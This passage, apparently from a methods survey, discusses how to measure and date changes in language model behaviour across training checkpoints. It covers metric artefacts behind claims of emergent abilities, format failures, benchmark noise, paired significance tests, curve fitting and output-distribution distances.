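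A threshold has a similar effect. In *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a model has a continuous score and passes an item when the score exceeds a threshold. The result for a single item can jump from 0 to 1 while the score rises smoothly. Multiple-choice accuracy works this way, because an item counts as wrong until the correct option scores higher than every other option. The average over a benchmark still tends to change smoothly if the items vary in difficulty, because they cross their thresholds at different times. If the items are nearly identical, they may all cross at once and make the average jump.

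Even a continuous measure such as probability can make a steady change look sudden. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the log-odds of the correct one (the logarithm of its probability divided by that of the wrong one) rise from −4 to 4 in steps of 2. The probability of the correct answer goes from 0.02 to 0.12, 0.50, 0.88 and 0.98, with most of the rise in the middle two steps. Log-odds are therefore a better scale than probability for deciding whether a change was sudden.

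### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it, larger models have it, and the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most reported cases came from the choice of metric. They tested GPT-3 models of four sizes on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. Accuracy rose sharply with size when the answer was four or five digits long. When they scored the same outputs by edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn the model's answer into the correct one, performance improved smoothly with size. With more test questions, even the small models scored above chance on plain accuracy.

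"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examined BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks on which others had reported emergent abilities. More than 92% of those reports relied on either exact match or whether the correct option had the highest probability. Several jumps in the scores of Google's LaMDA models disappeared under the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the truth. These comparisons were all between models of different sizes, but the same arithmetic applies to checkpoints of one model.

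Part of the BIG-Bench analysis used an emergence score, which divides the total improvement across model sizes by the typical change from one size to the next. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, objects that this score can miss obvious jumps. For example, four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% get an emergence score of 8.5, which is below the threshold that Schaeffer and colleagues used. The survey also lists tasks that it considers discontinuous under any metric, including modular arithmetic and some kinds of translation.

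In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights on the same corpus and tested checkpoints about every 43 billion tokens. They plotted scores on 12 benchmarks against pretraining loss instead of size or training time. Models of different sizes fell on the same curve, so a small model trained for longer performed like a larger one with the same loss.

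On eight of the benchmarks, scores improved from the beginning. On the other four (exam questions and mathematics word problems, each in English and Chinese), scores stayed at chance level until the loss had fallen to about 2.2, then climbed gradually. For the two exam benchmarks, MMLU and C-Eval, the team also tried continuous metrics. The probability of the correct option showed the same bend at the same loss. The Brier score improved earlier, but Du and colleagues argue that this wasn't progress on the task. With four options, a model that puts all its probability on "A" every time has an average Brier score of 1.5, while one that gives each option 25% scores 0.75, though neither has learned anything about the questions. They suspect that a similar baseline explains the smooth LaMDA curves, on which, by their reckoning, only the largest model did better than guessing.

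Exact match doesn't have to produce a jump in scores when the answers are short, as in trivia quizzes. TriviaQA uses exact match and was one of the eight benchmarks that improved from the beginning.

On the benchmarks where scores did stay flat at first, they rose gradually once the loss was low enough. This supports the claim that early results can't predict some later abilities, but not the claim that those abilities appear suddenly. The loss threshold of 2.2 applies only to this corpus and tokenizer. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) likewise found that small models of most sizes, trained on artificial sequences, gained an ability at about the same loss.

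Work from 2025 and 2026 has added cases of jumps in performance that remain under continuous metrics. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on addition with hundreds of seeds and tested them on longer numbers than those in training. At many model sizes, the runs split into a group that succeeded and a group that failed. The split remained when the team replaced exact match with a continuous counterpart, the highest loss on any token of the answer. The share of successful runs grew gradually with model size, so the average over seeds was fairly smooth even where a curve drawn from one run per size jumped.

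Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, gave Pythia models prompts such as a repeated sequence of numbers and tracked the probability of the correct next token. Within a single training run, this probability stayed very low and then jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints, at a different point for each seed. They tracked each prompt separately because the timing varied slightly between prompts, so averaging over many prompts would make the jump look smoother.

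A sudden change can be temporary. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave Olmo 3 32B sums whose answers were 1, 2 and 3, followed by a sum whose answer was 8. A model that continues the pattern in the answers outputs 4. Accuracy was 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion, while scores on common benchmarks remained stable throughout pretraining. The swings also appeared in the difference between the probabilities of the correct and incorrect answers. Log-odds would be a stricter test for both this result and the Pythia one, because a steady change in log-odds can produce a steep change in probability around 50%.

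*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported sudden changes in behaviour but not all, and that it remains unclear which of them reflect changes in a model's internal mechanisms. That seems a fair account of the dispute. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) also raises the question of what counts as having an ability. A four-digit sum with three correct digits earns partial credit under edit distance, but it is no use to someone who needs the total. It makes sense to plot both exact match and a partial-credit score across checkpoints. If only exact match jumps, the jump shows when the model became useful for the task, but not when it started to learn it.

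### When a checkpoint fails at the format

A checkpoint can also fail a test because it doesn't answer in the form that the scoring rule expects. For example, *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on 50 easy programming problems. The share of answers that ran directly and passed the tests fell from 52% to 10%. The code itself had become more correct, but the June version had begun to put triple quotes around it, which made it impossible to run as it stood.

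Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, objected that many readers had mistaken a change in behaviour for a loss of ability. They added that the study had tested whether models could identify prime numbers using only primes, so a model whose usual guess switched from "prime" to "not prime" would seem to have lost its mathematical skill. The formatting change still mattered, because the prompt had asked for code only and the quotes could break software that relied on the answers, but the 10% figure does not measure programming ability.

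Early checkpoints often have the same problem to a greater degree. Zhao and colleagues reset part of a small Qwen model at random and retrained it on news text mixed with MMLU questions, 80 times for each mixture. With 5% MMLU questions, most models scored close to 0% because they didn't produce a valid option letter. With 10%, some stayed near zero and others reached at least 25%, the level of guessing. With more than 20%, all scored around that level or higher. A multiple-choice score well below chance therefore suggests that the test is measuring format. But a score at chance doesn't rule out a format problem, since a model can produce valid letters without connecting them to the options.

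Format doesn't explain everything, though. Du and colleagues point out that RACE, a reading test, uses a prompt much like MMLU's, yet RACE scores rose from the beginning of training. They suggest that MMLU is harder.

The usual first remedy is a few-shot prompt, which includes solved examples to show the expected format. This helps only once a checkpoint can learn from examples, so an early rise in the score may reflect that skill instead of the one under study. Wen and colleagues found that models often copy patterns in the example answers. On one letter-counting task, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 did so throughout pretraining. Researchers should therefore mix the example answers and check whether a different mix changes the results.

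A second remedy is to test the same knowledge in several formats, such as option letters, full answers and free text. If a checkpoint does well only when it doesn't have to write a letter, the letter score probably underestimates what it has learned. Reporting only the best format's score at each checkpoint is risky, because the best of several noisy scores is too high on average, and the best format may change during the run.

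The third remedy is to fine-tune every checkpoint lightly on the task before testing it. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) did this with checkpoints of models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters to predict when an ability would appear in few-shot tests. Each checkpoint needs the same examples and training settings. Fine-tuning a very early checkpoint also helps show how much the examples teach by themselves. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest using several seeds, because with a borderline amount of task data some runs learned the format and others didn't. The score describes what a checkpoint can do after a little extra training, not how it behaved before fine-tuning.

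### What to hold fixed

A trajectory is interpretable only if the test stays the same from one checkpoint to the next:

| Setting | What to keep the same | What can go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Items | The questions and reference answers | Easier questions look like progress |
| Prompt | The exact wording, examples and spacing | A checkpoint may fail only because of the new format |
| Decoding | The temperature (how random the sampling is) and the number of samples per item | More attempts raise the chance of one correct answer |
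| Output length limit | The maximum number of tokens | Answers cut off before the end count as wrong |
| Judge | The model version, instructions and decoding settings | A stricter judge looks like a decline |

A fixed setting can still favour some checkpoints over others. If a model's typical answer grows from 2,000 to 10,000 tokens during reinforcement learning, an 8,000-token limit will cut off many of the later answers but few of the early ones. The limit should leave room for the longest answers, and researchers should report how many answers reach it. Prompts cause a similar problem when comparing checkpoints from before and after the start of post-training, because an assistant is trained with markers around the user's message that are rare in a base model's training data. Researchers can test both sets of checkpoints with and without the markers to measure how much of the difference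 comes from the prompt.

The judge is the hardest setting to keep fixed, because a provider can update or withdraw a commercial model during a study. A judge with downloadable weights avoids this. Researchers should also save every raw output so they can rescore the whole run if they change the judge or find a fault in a scoring rule. In the ChatGPT study, for example, removing the triple quotes from saved answers separated the formatting change from the quality of the code.

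## Telling a change from noise and dating it

Keeping the test fixed removes some misleading differences between checkpoints, but the results still vary by chance with the choice of questions, the sampling of answers and the training run itself. Before researchers can date a change, they have to show that it is larger than chance would produce.

### Where the variation comes from

| Source | How to measure it | How to reduce it |
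|---|---|---|
| Choice of items | Draw new samples from the items and recompute the score | Use more items, and the same ones for every checkpoint |
| Random decoding | Test the same checkpoint several times | Take more samples per item, or score probabilities |
| Neighbouring checkpoints | Compare checkpoints from a stretch where the score is flat | Average over several checkpoints |
| Initial weights | Train several models that differ only in their initial weights | Average over runs |
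| Data order | Train several models on the same data in different orders | Average over runs |

The choice of items matters most in small tests. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports scores on 1,000 of the 3,270 questions in BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. At 80% accuracy, the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points for a sample of 1,000 and 0.7 for the full set. But if every checkpoint answers the same 1,000 questions, an unusually easy sample raises all the scores, so much of the error cancels out when checkpoints are compared.

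Random decoding affects only generated answers. If a checkpoint solves each of 100 problems in 30% of attempts, its score has a standard error of 4.6 points with one attempt per problem and 1.1 points with 16. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, removes this randomness but makes the score sensitive to tiny changes in the weights. When two tokens are nearly tied, a small update can change the first word of an answer and everything after it, which adds noise to comparisons between checkpoints.

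Measuring the noise from initial weights and data order is expensive because each measurement requires another training run. The PolyPythias runs varied both at once. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) separated their effects by training ten models with different initial weights and ten with different data orders, all with about one billion parameters.

### Measuring the noise

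Heineman and colleagues compared four estimates of noise on each benchmark:

- **Seed noise:** average the score over the last n checkpoints of each run, then take the standard deviation across runs with different initial weights.
- **Data-order noise:** do the same for runs with different data orders.
- **Total variation:** take the average absolute change between successive checkpoints over the whole run and subtract the average net improvement. A curve that only ever rises has a total variation of zero.
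- **Checkpoint-to-checkpoint noise:** take the standard deviation of the score over the last n checkpoints of a single run.

The last estimate, which uses neighbouring checkpoints from one run, needs no extra training. Across benchmarks, it correlated strongly with the other three (R² of 0.82 for seed noise, 0.86 for data order and 0.95 for total variation), so a benchmark that is noisy at the end of one run is usually noisy across seeds as well. But the correlation doesn't make the quantities equal, so an error bar computed from neighbouring checkpoints doesn't show how much results would differ with another seed.

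Heineman and colleagues define noise as this standard deviation divided by the mean score, which allows comparisons between benchmarks with different units:

$$\text{noise} = \frac{1}{\bar m}\sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(m_i-\bar m)^2}$$

Here m<sub>1</sub> to m<sub>n</sub> are the scores of the last n checkpoints. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, the scores of the last 30 checkpoints of a one-billion-weight model spanned 1.7 percentage points. Thirty independent draws from a normal distribution typically span about four standard deviations, so the standard deviation was probably around 0.42 points.

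Estimating the noise well takes a fair number of checkpoints. The team drew random samples from the last 30 checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B and compared each sample's standard deviation with that of all 30. On ARC-Challenge, samples of five came within 20% of the full value only 44% of the time, while samples of 20 did so 98% of the time. The 98% figure is inflated because any 20 of the 30 checkpoints are bound to resemble the full set.

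On MMLU, the standard deviation across five sampled checkpoints never came within 20% of the standard deviation across all 30, and about one sample in six missed by more than 100%. A single outlying checkpoint would produce this pattern, because a sample of five includes any given checkpoint one time in six. Plotting the scores before computing their standard deviation helps catch such an outlier.

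### Signal between models and signal within a run

Noise matters only in relation to the differences a benchmark is supposed to detect. Heineman and colleagues call these differences the signal, and measure them across models trained with similar amounts of compute:

$$\text{signal} = \frac{\max_{j,k}|m_j-m_k|}{\bar m}$$

The signal is the gap between the best and worst final scores, divided by the mean. The signal-to-noise ratio is the signal divided by the noise.

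They tested the ratio on a common decision, choosing between two training corpora. Developers often train a small model on each and pick the corpus whose model scores higher. Using 25 corpora, the team checked how often small models (60 to 750 million weights) ranked a pair in the same order as models with one billion weights. Neither signal nor noise alone predicted this agreement well, but their ratio did much better, with an R² of 0.626 across benchmarks. The team chose this definition of signal from about twenty because it correlated best with correct decisions, so the figure may be a little high, although another definition, the relative standard deviation, did almost as well.

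This signal measures how much scores differ between models, so a benchmark with little signal can still be useful for following one run. HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the plausible continuation of a story, had little noise but also little signal, because models trained on different corpora had similar scores. Its score could still climb steadily as each model trained.

For a change within one run, it makes more sense to compare the average score of a checkpoints before the change with that of b checkpoints after it:

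$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\bar m_{\text{after}}-\bar m_{\text{before}}}{s\sqrt{\frac{1}{a}+\frac{1}{b}}}$$

If the checkpoint noise has a standard deviation s of 0.42 percentage points, a one-point gain between two single checkpoints is 1.7 times its standard error, which is unconvincing. The same gain between the averages of five checkpoints on each side is 3.8 times its standard error. Both ratios assume that the checkpoints' errors are independent, and they are too high when neighbouring checkpoints share some of their error, as they often do.

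Researchers should estimate the noise s from a flat stretch near the change. Noise measured at the end of a run may be too low for the middle, where the learning rate is higher. If there is no flat stretch, they can take the root mean square of the differences between successive checkpoints and divide it by √2. Taking differences removes most of a slow trend.

A standard deviation over the whole run would count improvement from learning as noise. *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (Fatimah, Corrêa and colleagues, 2026) describes LilMoo, a Hindi model with 0.6 billion weights, and computes a signal-to-noise ratio by dividing each benchmark's mean score by its standard deviation over checkpoints. A benchmark where the model climbs from 25% to 60% therefore gets a lower ratio than one where it stays near 25%. The paper also uses the rank correlation between score and training step, which rewards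 steady improvement, and drops four of its ten benchmarks.

### Dropping or repairing noisy benchmarks

Ettinger and colleagues used the method from "Signal and Noise" to choose benchmarks for Olmo 3. They measured noise on the last 50 checkpoints of OLMo 2 13B, and signal on ten base models from other developers with similar training compute. As a result, they replaced samples of 1,000 questions with full test sets where they could, and removed some benchmarks, especially those whose questions have only two possible answers.

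On BoolQ, models tended to swing between favouring the more common answer and the rarer one. Suppose "yes" is right for 60% of the questions. A model that goes from always answering "yes" to always answering "no" drops from 60% to 40% accuracy without learning or forgetting anything about the passages. Adding questions doesn't help, because it only measures each swing more precisely.

CruxEval, which asks models to predict the input or output of a short program, was also too noisy to include in the average. The team kept it as a separate score because no other benchmark measured the same skill.

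Someone studying a particular behaviour can't simply switch to a less noisy benchmark. Balancing a yes-or-no test so that each answer is correct half the time helps, because a model that always gives the same answer then scores 50% whichever one it gives. Plotting the share of "yes" answers next to the accuracy directly shows swings between "yes" and "no".

Changing the measure can reduce noise more than changing the items. Heineman and colleagues replaced each benchmark's usual score with bits per byte, the negative base-2 log-probability of the correct answer divided by its length in bytes. For models with one billion weights, the signal-to-noise ratio rose from 2.0 to 41.8 on MBPP (programming problems) and from 1.2 to 7.0 on GSM8K (mathematics word problems). But a smoother curve does not necessarily measure the skill better, because the probability of wrong answers can rise along with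 that of correct ones, as it did in the word-choice task of Shirin Abkenar and colleagues.

### Merging checkpoints, and what it hides

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025) propose in *MaP* to reduce the noise in the weights before testing. At each evaluation point, they average the weights of the last N checkpoints and test the merged model. Training continues from the unmerged checkpoint, so merging does not affect the run.

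They treat each checkpoint as an ideal set of weights plus random noise with variance Σ. If the noise in different checkpoints has an average correlation of ρ̄, the noise in the merged weights has variance

$$\frac{\Sigma}{N}\left[1+(N-1)\bar\rho\right]$$

Merging four checkpoints cuts the variance to a quarter if their noise is independent, but only to 62.5% if the noise has a pairwise correlation of 0.5. Wang and colleagues expect a correlation near zero because their checkpoints are billions of tokens apart. They base this on optimisation theory and did not measure the correlation in their own runs.

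Kendall's τ is 1 if every later checkpoint outscores every earlier one and close to 0 if the order is random. Merging four checkpoints raised τ from 0.24 to 0.75 on the reading test RACE and from 0.22 to 0.70 on CMATH, a set of Chinese school mathematics problems, but lowered it from 0.25 to 0.20 on MMLU.

For generated answers, Wang and colleagues combine merging with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. On GSM8K, τ rose from 0.50 for pass@1 to 0.72 for pass@16, both computed from 16 attempts per problem. They attribute the steadier trend to lower sampling variance, but that can't be the whole explanation. If a model solves a problem in 5% of attempts, the share of correct answers among 16 attempts has a standard deviation of about 0.05. Pass@16 from the same attempts is either 0 or 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.50. If the success rate doubles to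 10%, the expected pass@16 rises from 0.56 to 0.81. This is larger than the 0.05 rise in the expected share of correct answers, but smaller relative to the noise. Perhaps a model's ability to solve a problem at all develops more steadily than its success rate.

A merged model can score higher than every checkpoint that went into it. Wang and colleagues see this as an advantage, because merging approximates the effect of lowering the learning rate. Merging therefore helps estimate how capable the model would be if training finished with a lowered learning rate, but it doesn't show how a particular checkpoint behaved.

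Merging can also erase real but temporary changes. In the arithmetic test by Wen and colleagues, Olmo 3 32B's accuracy briefly fell to zero and then recovered. Merging the checkpoints from before, during and after the drop would replace all three scores with one. Kendall's τ does not guard against this, because a real dip lowers it just as noise does.

Successive merged models also share most of their checkpoints (three of four when N = 4), so neighbouring points on the curve would look alike even if the unmerged checkpoints varied a lot.

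Averaging scores is a simpler alternative. Heineman and colleagues found that it raised the share of correct decisions on their 30-benchmark average from 68.9% to 71.3%. Wang and colleagues object that a moving average lags when a model is improving quickly, because it includes older, lower scores. This objection is fair when dating a change, and it is a good reason to plot the individual scores under any smoothed or merged curve.

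### Comparing two checkpoints on the same items

When two checkpoints answer the same questions, comparing only their total scores wastes information. Suppose the earlier one gets 40 of 100 items right and the later one gets 50:

| | Later checkpoint right | Later checkpoint wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Earlier checkpoint right** | 36 | 4 |
| **Earlier checkpoint wrong** | 14 | 46 |

An unpaired test treats these as two separate samples of questions. The difference of 10 points has a standard error of about 7.0 points, which gives a p-value of about 0.15. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large, in either direction, if the two checkpoints were equally good.

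McNemar's test looks only at the 18 items on which the result changed. If the checkpoints were equally good, each of these items would be as likely to turn positive (from wrong to right) as negative, like a coin toss. Here 14 turned positive and 4 negative. The exact two-sided p-value is twice the probability of four or fewer heads in 18 tosses:

$$p = 2\sum_{i=0}^{4}\binom{18}{i}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{18} = \frac{8{,}096}{262{,}144}\approx 0.03$$

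The other 82 items favour neither checkpoint, so they don't enter the calculation. Pairing reduces the standard error of the difference to about 4.1 points. An unpaired comparison would need nearly three times as many items to reach the same precision.

The advantage depends on how many items change in each direction. If 30 items had turned positive and 20 negative, the totals would still be 40 and 50, but the p-value would be about 0.20. If 20 had changed each way, accuracy would be the same at both checkpoints and the test would detect no change, even though the model now gets a different set of questions right. Measures of distance between whole output distributions detect such changes better.

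McNemar's test assumes that items change independently, but sentences built from one template, like those in BLiMP, tend to change together. Resampling whole templates instead of single sentences gives a more realistic margin of error. For log-probabilities, researchers can compute the difference on each item and divide the average difference by its standard error. This also accounts for how much each item changed.

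A small p-value shows that two sets of weights differ on questions of this kind, but not that the difference lasts. The collapse in the arithmetic test would be highly significant in a comparison with either neighbouring checkpoint, and so would a BoolQ swing measured on a few thousand questions. To establish a lasting change, researchers also need to compare the difference with the checkpoint noise and check that it persists in later checkpoints.

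### Testing many checkpoints

The p-value of 0.03 applies to a pair of checkpoints chosen in advance. Suppose a researcher instead compares ten later checkpoints with the first one and reports the best result. If nothing had changed and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one p-value this small would be

$$1-(1-0.031)^{10}\approx 0.27$$

So the chance of seeing such a result by coincidence is closer to one in four than to 3%. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons. With ten comparisons, 0.031 becomes 0.31. At least 16 of the 18 changed items would have to turn positive for the corrected value to fall below 0.05, because 15 against 3 gives 0.0075 before correction and 0.075 after. Comparing the ten later checkpoints with each other as well would raise the number of comparisons to 55.

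Ten comparisons with the same starting checkpoint aren't independent. If that checkpoint happened to score unusually low, all ten later ones may look like improvements. The Bonferroni correction is still statistically valid, because it doesn't require independence, but it can't correct for an unusual starting checkpoint. An average over several early checkpoints is a safer baseline.

With more items, a change of the same size is more likely to remain significant after the correction. If 1,000 items changed in the same proportions, 140 would turn positive and 40 negative, and the p-value would remain tiny after any reasonable correction. The main doubt would then be checkpoint noise, which adding items can't reduce.

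Researchers can also search for the change on half of the items and test it on the other half. This guards against a lucky choice of questions, but the results on both halves come from the same checkpoints. Finding the change in a training run with one seed and testing it in a run with another guards against chance effects of a single run as well.

### Dating a change with a fitted curve

The simplest way to date a change is to take the first checkpoint at which the score passes a set level. A noisy score can pass that level by luck, and each checkpoint tested before the real change gives it another chance to do so, so these dates tend to be too early. Fatimah and colleagues recorded when LilMoo first beat guessing by 5 points on each of their benchmarks. On film-review sentiment, it did so at the first checkpoint they tested, scoring 38.7% against a threshold of 38.0%. Its scores on that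 benchmark tended to fall over the rest of training.

Fitting a curve to the scores from all the checkpoints reduces the influence of a single lucky score. In *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, Chang and Bergen (2021) used this method to estimate when models learned each of 611 words from a standard checklist of children's vocabulary. They trained four models, including versions of GPT-2 and BERT, and tested each at about 200 points in training. At each point, they computed a word's average surprisal, in bits, over up to 512 of its occurrences. They then fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, to each word's surprisal against the logarithm of the step number.

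One study counted a word as learned when its fitted surprisal curve came halfway from chance to the lowest surprisal the model reached for that word. For the word "for" in one model, chance was 14.9 bits and the minimum was 4.4, so the cut-off was about 9.65 bits. Moving the cut-off changed the dates but hardly affected the main conclusions about which kinds of words are learned earlier. The models learned frequent words first, and frequency alone accounted for over 90% of the variation in when they learned words, compared with about 1% for children.

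Chang and Bergen rejected the midpoint of the sigmoid as the date of a change because a sigmoid can fit the data well even when its ends lie far outside the range of the data. In the curve fitted to the word "for", the upper end was at 156,753.5 bits and the midpoint was at step 10<sup>−9.6</sup>, before the first step.

A single sigmoid also has only one slope, so it can't fit the two separate falls in surprisal that many words show. Models first learn how common a word is and later learn to use its context, and surprisal often levels off in between. *Babysit A Language Model From Scratch* (2024) therefore uses a double sigmoid, with a plateau between two falls. *A Distributional Perspective on Word Learning in Neural Language Models* (2025) instead counts a word as learned once its curve changes little between neighbouring points. This avoids choosing a surprisal threshold, but a long plateau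 midway could be mistaken for the end of learning.

Estimated dates can depend more on the choice of statistical model than on the data. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026) used observations of children aged 8 to 36 months. With a model in which learning speeds up with age, the estimated ages at which children learn the words ranged from 14 to 35 months. Without this acceleration, they ranged from 5 to 254 months (about 21 years).

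### Forgetting and false early dates

Averaging over hundreds of occurrences hides much of how individual predictions change. In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023) tracked a small GPT-2 model's predictions for one million tokens, each in a fixed context, across five training runs with different seeds and data orders. They saved 222 checkpoints per run, at intervals that grew from 100 steps to 25,000.

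Because many of these curves rise and fall more than once, the team fitted a curve made of 25 linear segments. They dated each token to the first time this curve passed the halfway level. They also measured forgettability, the total amount by which surprisal rises along the fitted curve. A token whose surprisal falls from 12 bits to 4, rises to 7 and falls again to 3 has a forgettability of 3 bits.

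The correlation between runs was 0.84 for the dates and 0.79 for forgettability. A typical token's curve in one run was closer to the same token's curve in another run than to the curves of 99.93% of other tokens. Many sudden rises and falls in surprisal therefore recur with different seeds and data orders, so smoothing them away as noise would be a mistake.

Agreement between seeds doesn't make a date meaningful, though. Chang and colleagues looked at 122 tokens that were very improbable given the four tokens before them and also had some of the earliest dates. In 89% of cases, surprisal reached its minimum within the first 1,000 steps and then rose substantially. In 96%, it never improved on chance by more than 5%. The dates were early because the models barely learned these tokens, so they quickly reached half of a tiny improvement.

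It is safer to date only items that improve by a set minimum and to report the rest as not learned. When a behaviour comes and goes, the date it first crosses the threshold and the start of its last stretch above the threshold can be far apart, so both are worth reporting.

### Logarithmic axes and breaks chosen afterwards

A logarithmic time axis makes early changes visible but can make steady progress look sudden. Suppose a score rises steadily from 0% at the start of training to 50% at step 100,000, which would be a straight line on an ordinary axis. On a logarithmic axis running from step 1 to step 100,000, the first 10,000 steps take up four-fifths of the width. The score reaches only 5% in that stretch, so the curve stays near the bottom and then climbs steeply in the last fifth.

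Errors in dates are easy to misread on a logarithmic scale. An uncertainty of ±0.1 in the base-10 logarithm of the step number looks equally wide everywhere on the plot, but it covers about 790 to 1,260 around step 1,000 and 79,000 to 126,000 around step 100,000.

Instead of an S-shaped curve, researchers sometimes fit a straight line with a break:

$$y(t)=c+b\,t+d\,\max(0,\,t-\tau)$$

The slope is b before the break at step τ and b + d after it. The procedure tries every possible τ and keeps the one with the smallest squared error, so it always returns a break, even for a smooth curve. In the example of steady progress, it would find no change in slope if t were the step number, but a large change if t were the logarithm of the step number.

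Testing the break as if its position had been fixed in advance repeats the problem of multiple comparisons. Among ten checkpoints from a flat stretch with the ARC-Challenge noise of 0.42 points, the largest difference between neighbours will typically be around one point. Anyone who picks out that interval afterwards will see what looks like a change, and can probably find something in the training data to explain it.

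To account for having searched for the best break point, researchers can simulate many curves with the same noise and a smooth trend but no break, find the best break in each, and count how often it improves the fit as much as the break in the observed data did. If that happens in 20% of the simulations, the observed break is weak evidence that the trend changed abruptly. The simulated trend needs to be realistic, because a broken line almost always fits a gentle bend better than a straight line does.

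The date of a change also needs a margin of error. Resampling the questions and refitting the curve each time shows how much the date depends on the questions, and repeating the fit on training runs with other seeds shows how much it depends on the run. Neither makes up for missing checkpoints. If a fitted curve crosses the level at step 1,437 but the nearest checkpoints are at steps 1,000 and 2,000, the exact step depends on the assumed shape of the curve, so it is better to report the date as "between steps 1,000 and 2,000".

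## Describing how the whole output distribution moves

The measures described so far each test a chosen behaviour, such as grammar or arithmetic, but a model can also change in ways nobody has written a test for. To catch such changes, researchers can compare a checkpoint's whole output distribution (the probabilities it gives to every possible continuation of a prompt) with that of an earlier checkpoint, a run with another seed, or a predictor simple enough to understand completely.

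### Distances between checkpoints

Physicists usually detect a phase transition, such as water boiling, by tracking one quantity that summarises the system's state, such as density, as the temperature changes. Finding the right quantity takes insight, so some physicists instead measure how much the system's whole distribution of states differs on either side of each candidate transition point, and look for peaks in that difference. *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* (Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to generated text, with the training step in place of temperature.

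One measure of the difference is the total variation distance:

$$D_{\text{TV}}(p,q)=\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x |p(x)-q(x)|$$

Here p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities that the earlier and later checkpoints give to text x. If the only possible answers are "yes" and "no", and the probability of "yes" falls from 0.9 to 0.2, then each answer's probability changes by 0.7 and the distance is half of 1.4, or 0.7. The distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no text in common.

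The distance also measures how easily someone who knows both distributions can tell from one answer which checkpoint wrote it. The best strategy is to guess the earlier checkpoint after "yes" and the later one after "no". If each checkpoint is equally likely to be the one answering, this guess is right (1 + 0.70)/2 = 85% of the time.

Arnold and colleagues mostly use a variant called the linear dissimilarity, where the guesser states a probability instead of a firm choice. After "yes", the probability that the earlier checkpoint wrote it is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2), or 0.82. After "no", the probability for the later one is 0.8/0.9, or 0.89. The function g(x) = 2x − 1 rescales the probability given to the true source, so that complete uncertainty counts as 0 and certainty as 1. Averaging over answers from both checkpoints gives

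$$D_{\text{lin}}(p,q)=\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x \frac{(p(x)-q(x))^2}{p(x)+q(x)}=\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{0.49}{1.1}+\frac{0.49}{0.9}\right)\approx 0.49$$

Linear dissimilarity squares changes in probability, which makes small changes very small. If the probability of "yes" goes from 0.50 to 0.55, the total variation distance is 0.05 but the linear dissimilarity is 0.0025. If the same rise is spread over five checkpoints, each step contributes about 0.0001. A fast change therefore stands out more than it would under total variation, which helps with finding transitions but can make them look more abrupt.

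Nobody can compute these sums directly for longer texts, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10<sup>47</sup> ten-token outputs. In their training experiments, Arnold and colleagues instead sampled 1,536 ten-token texts per prompt from each checkpoint and computed how probable each text was under the checkpoints being compared. This method requires token probabilities. Without them, one can train a classifier to tell apart texts from two checkpoints and use its predictions to approximate the distance.

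The distance between two checkpoints' output distributions also depends on output length, so distances are comparable only when they are measured on outputs of the same length. Suppose one checkpoint outputs "yes" with probability 0.55 and another with probability 0.45, independently at each of 100 positions. The total variation distance is 0.10 for a single position but about 0.68 for all 100.

The team first tried the method on a case with a known answer. They gave models the prompt "T is larger than 42. True or False?" and varied the number T. The outputs of Mistral-7B-Instruct, a model trained to follow instructions, changed sharply around 42, while those of several base models did not. When the prompt was just a number, the Pythia models had a peak between 2020 and 2021, probably because their tokenizer stores most numbers up to 2020 as one token and splits larger ones into two. The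 peak was real but probably had little to do with what the models had learned about numbers, so it is worth reading some of the outputs on either side of a peak before interpreting it.

### The window length

For each point between two checkpoints, the method averages the distributions of the L checkpoints before it, does the same for the L checkpoints after it, and measures the distance between the two averages. With L = 1, it compares neighbouring checkpoints.

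A larger L helps separate lasting changes from brief ones. Suppose the probability of "yes" is 0.5 throughout, except at one checkpoint where it jumps to 0.9. In another run, it rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and stays there. The highest linear dissimilarities are:

| Change | L = 1 | L = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| One outlying checkpoint | 0.19 | 0.004 |
| Lasting rise | 0.19 | 0.19 |

With L = 1, the two cases have equally high peaks. The outlier produces two peaks in a row, one when the outputs shift at the outlier and one when they shift back, but so would two separate changes. The simplest check is to compare the checkpoints on either side of the suspected outlier with each other.

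Like merging checkpoints, a large window hides temporary changes and makes dates less precise. It also accumulates slow drift. If "yes" gains 0.01 in probability at every checkpoint, the total variation distance is 0.01 with L = 1 and 0.06 with L = 6, so curve heights aren't comparable across window lengths.

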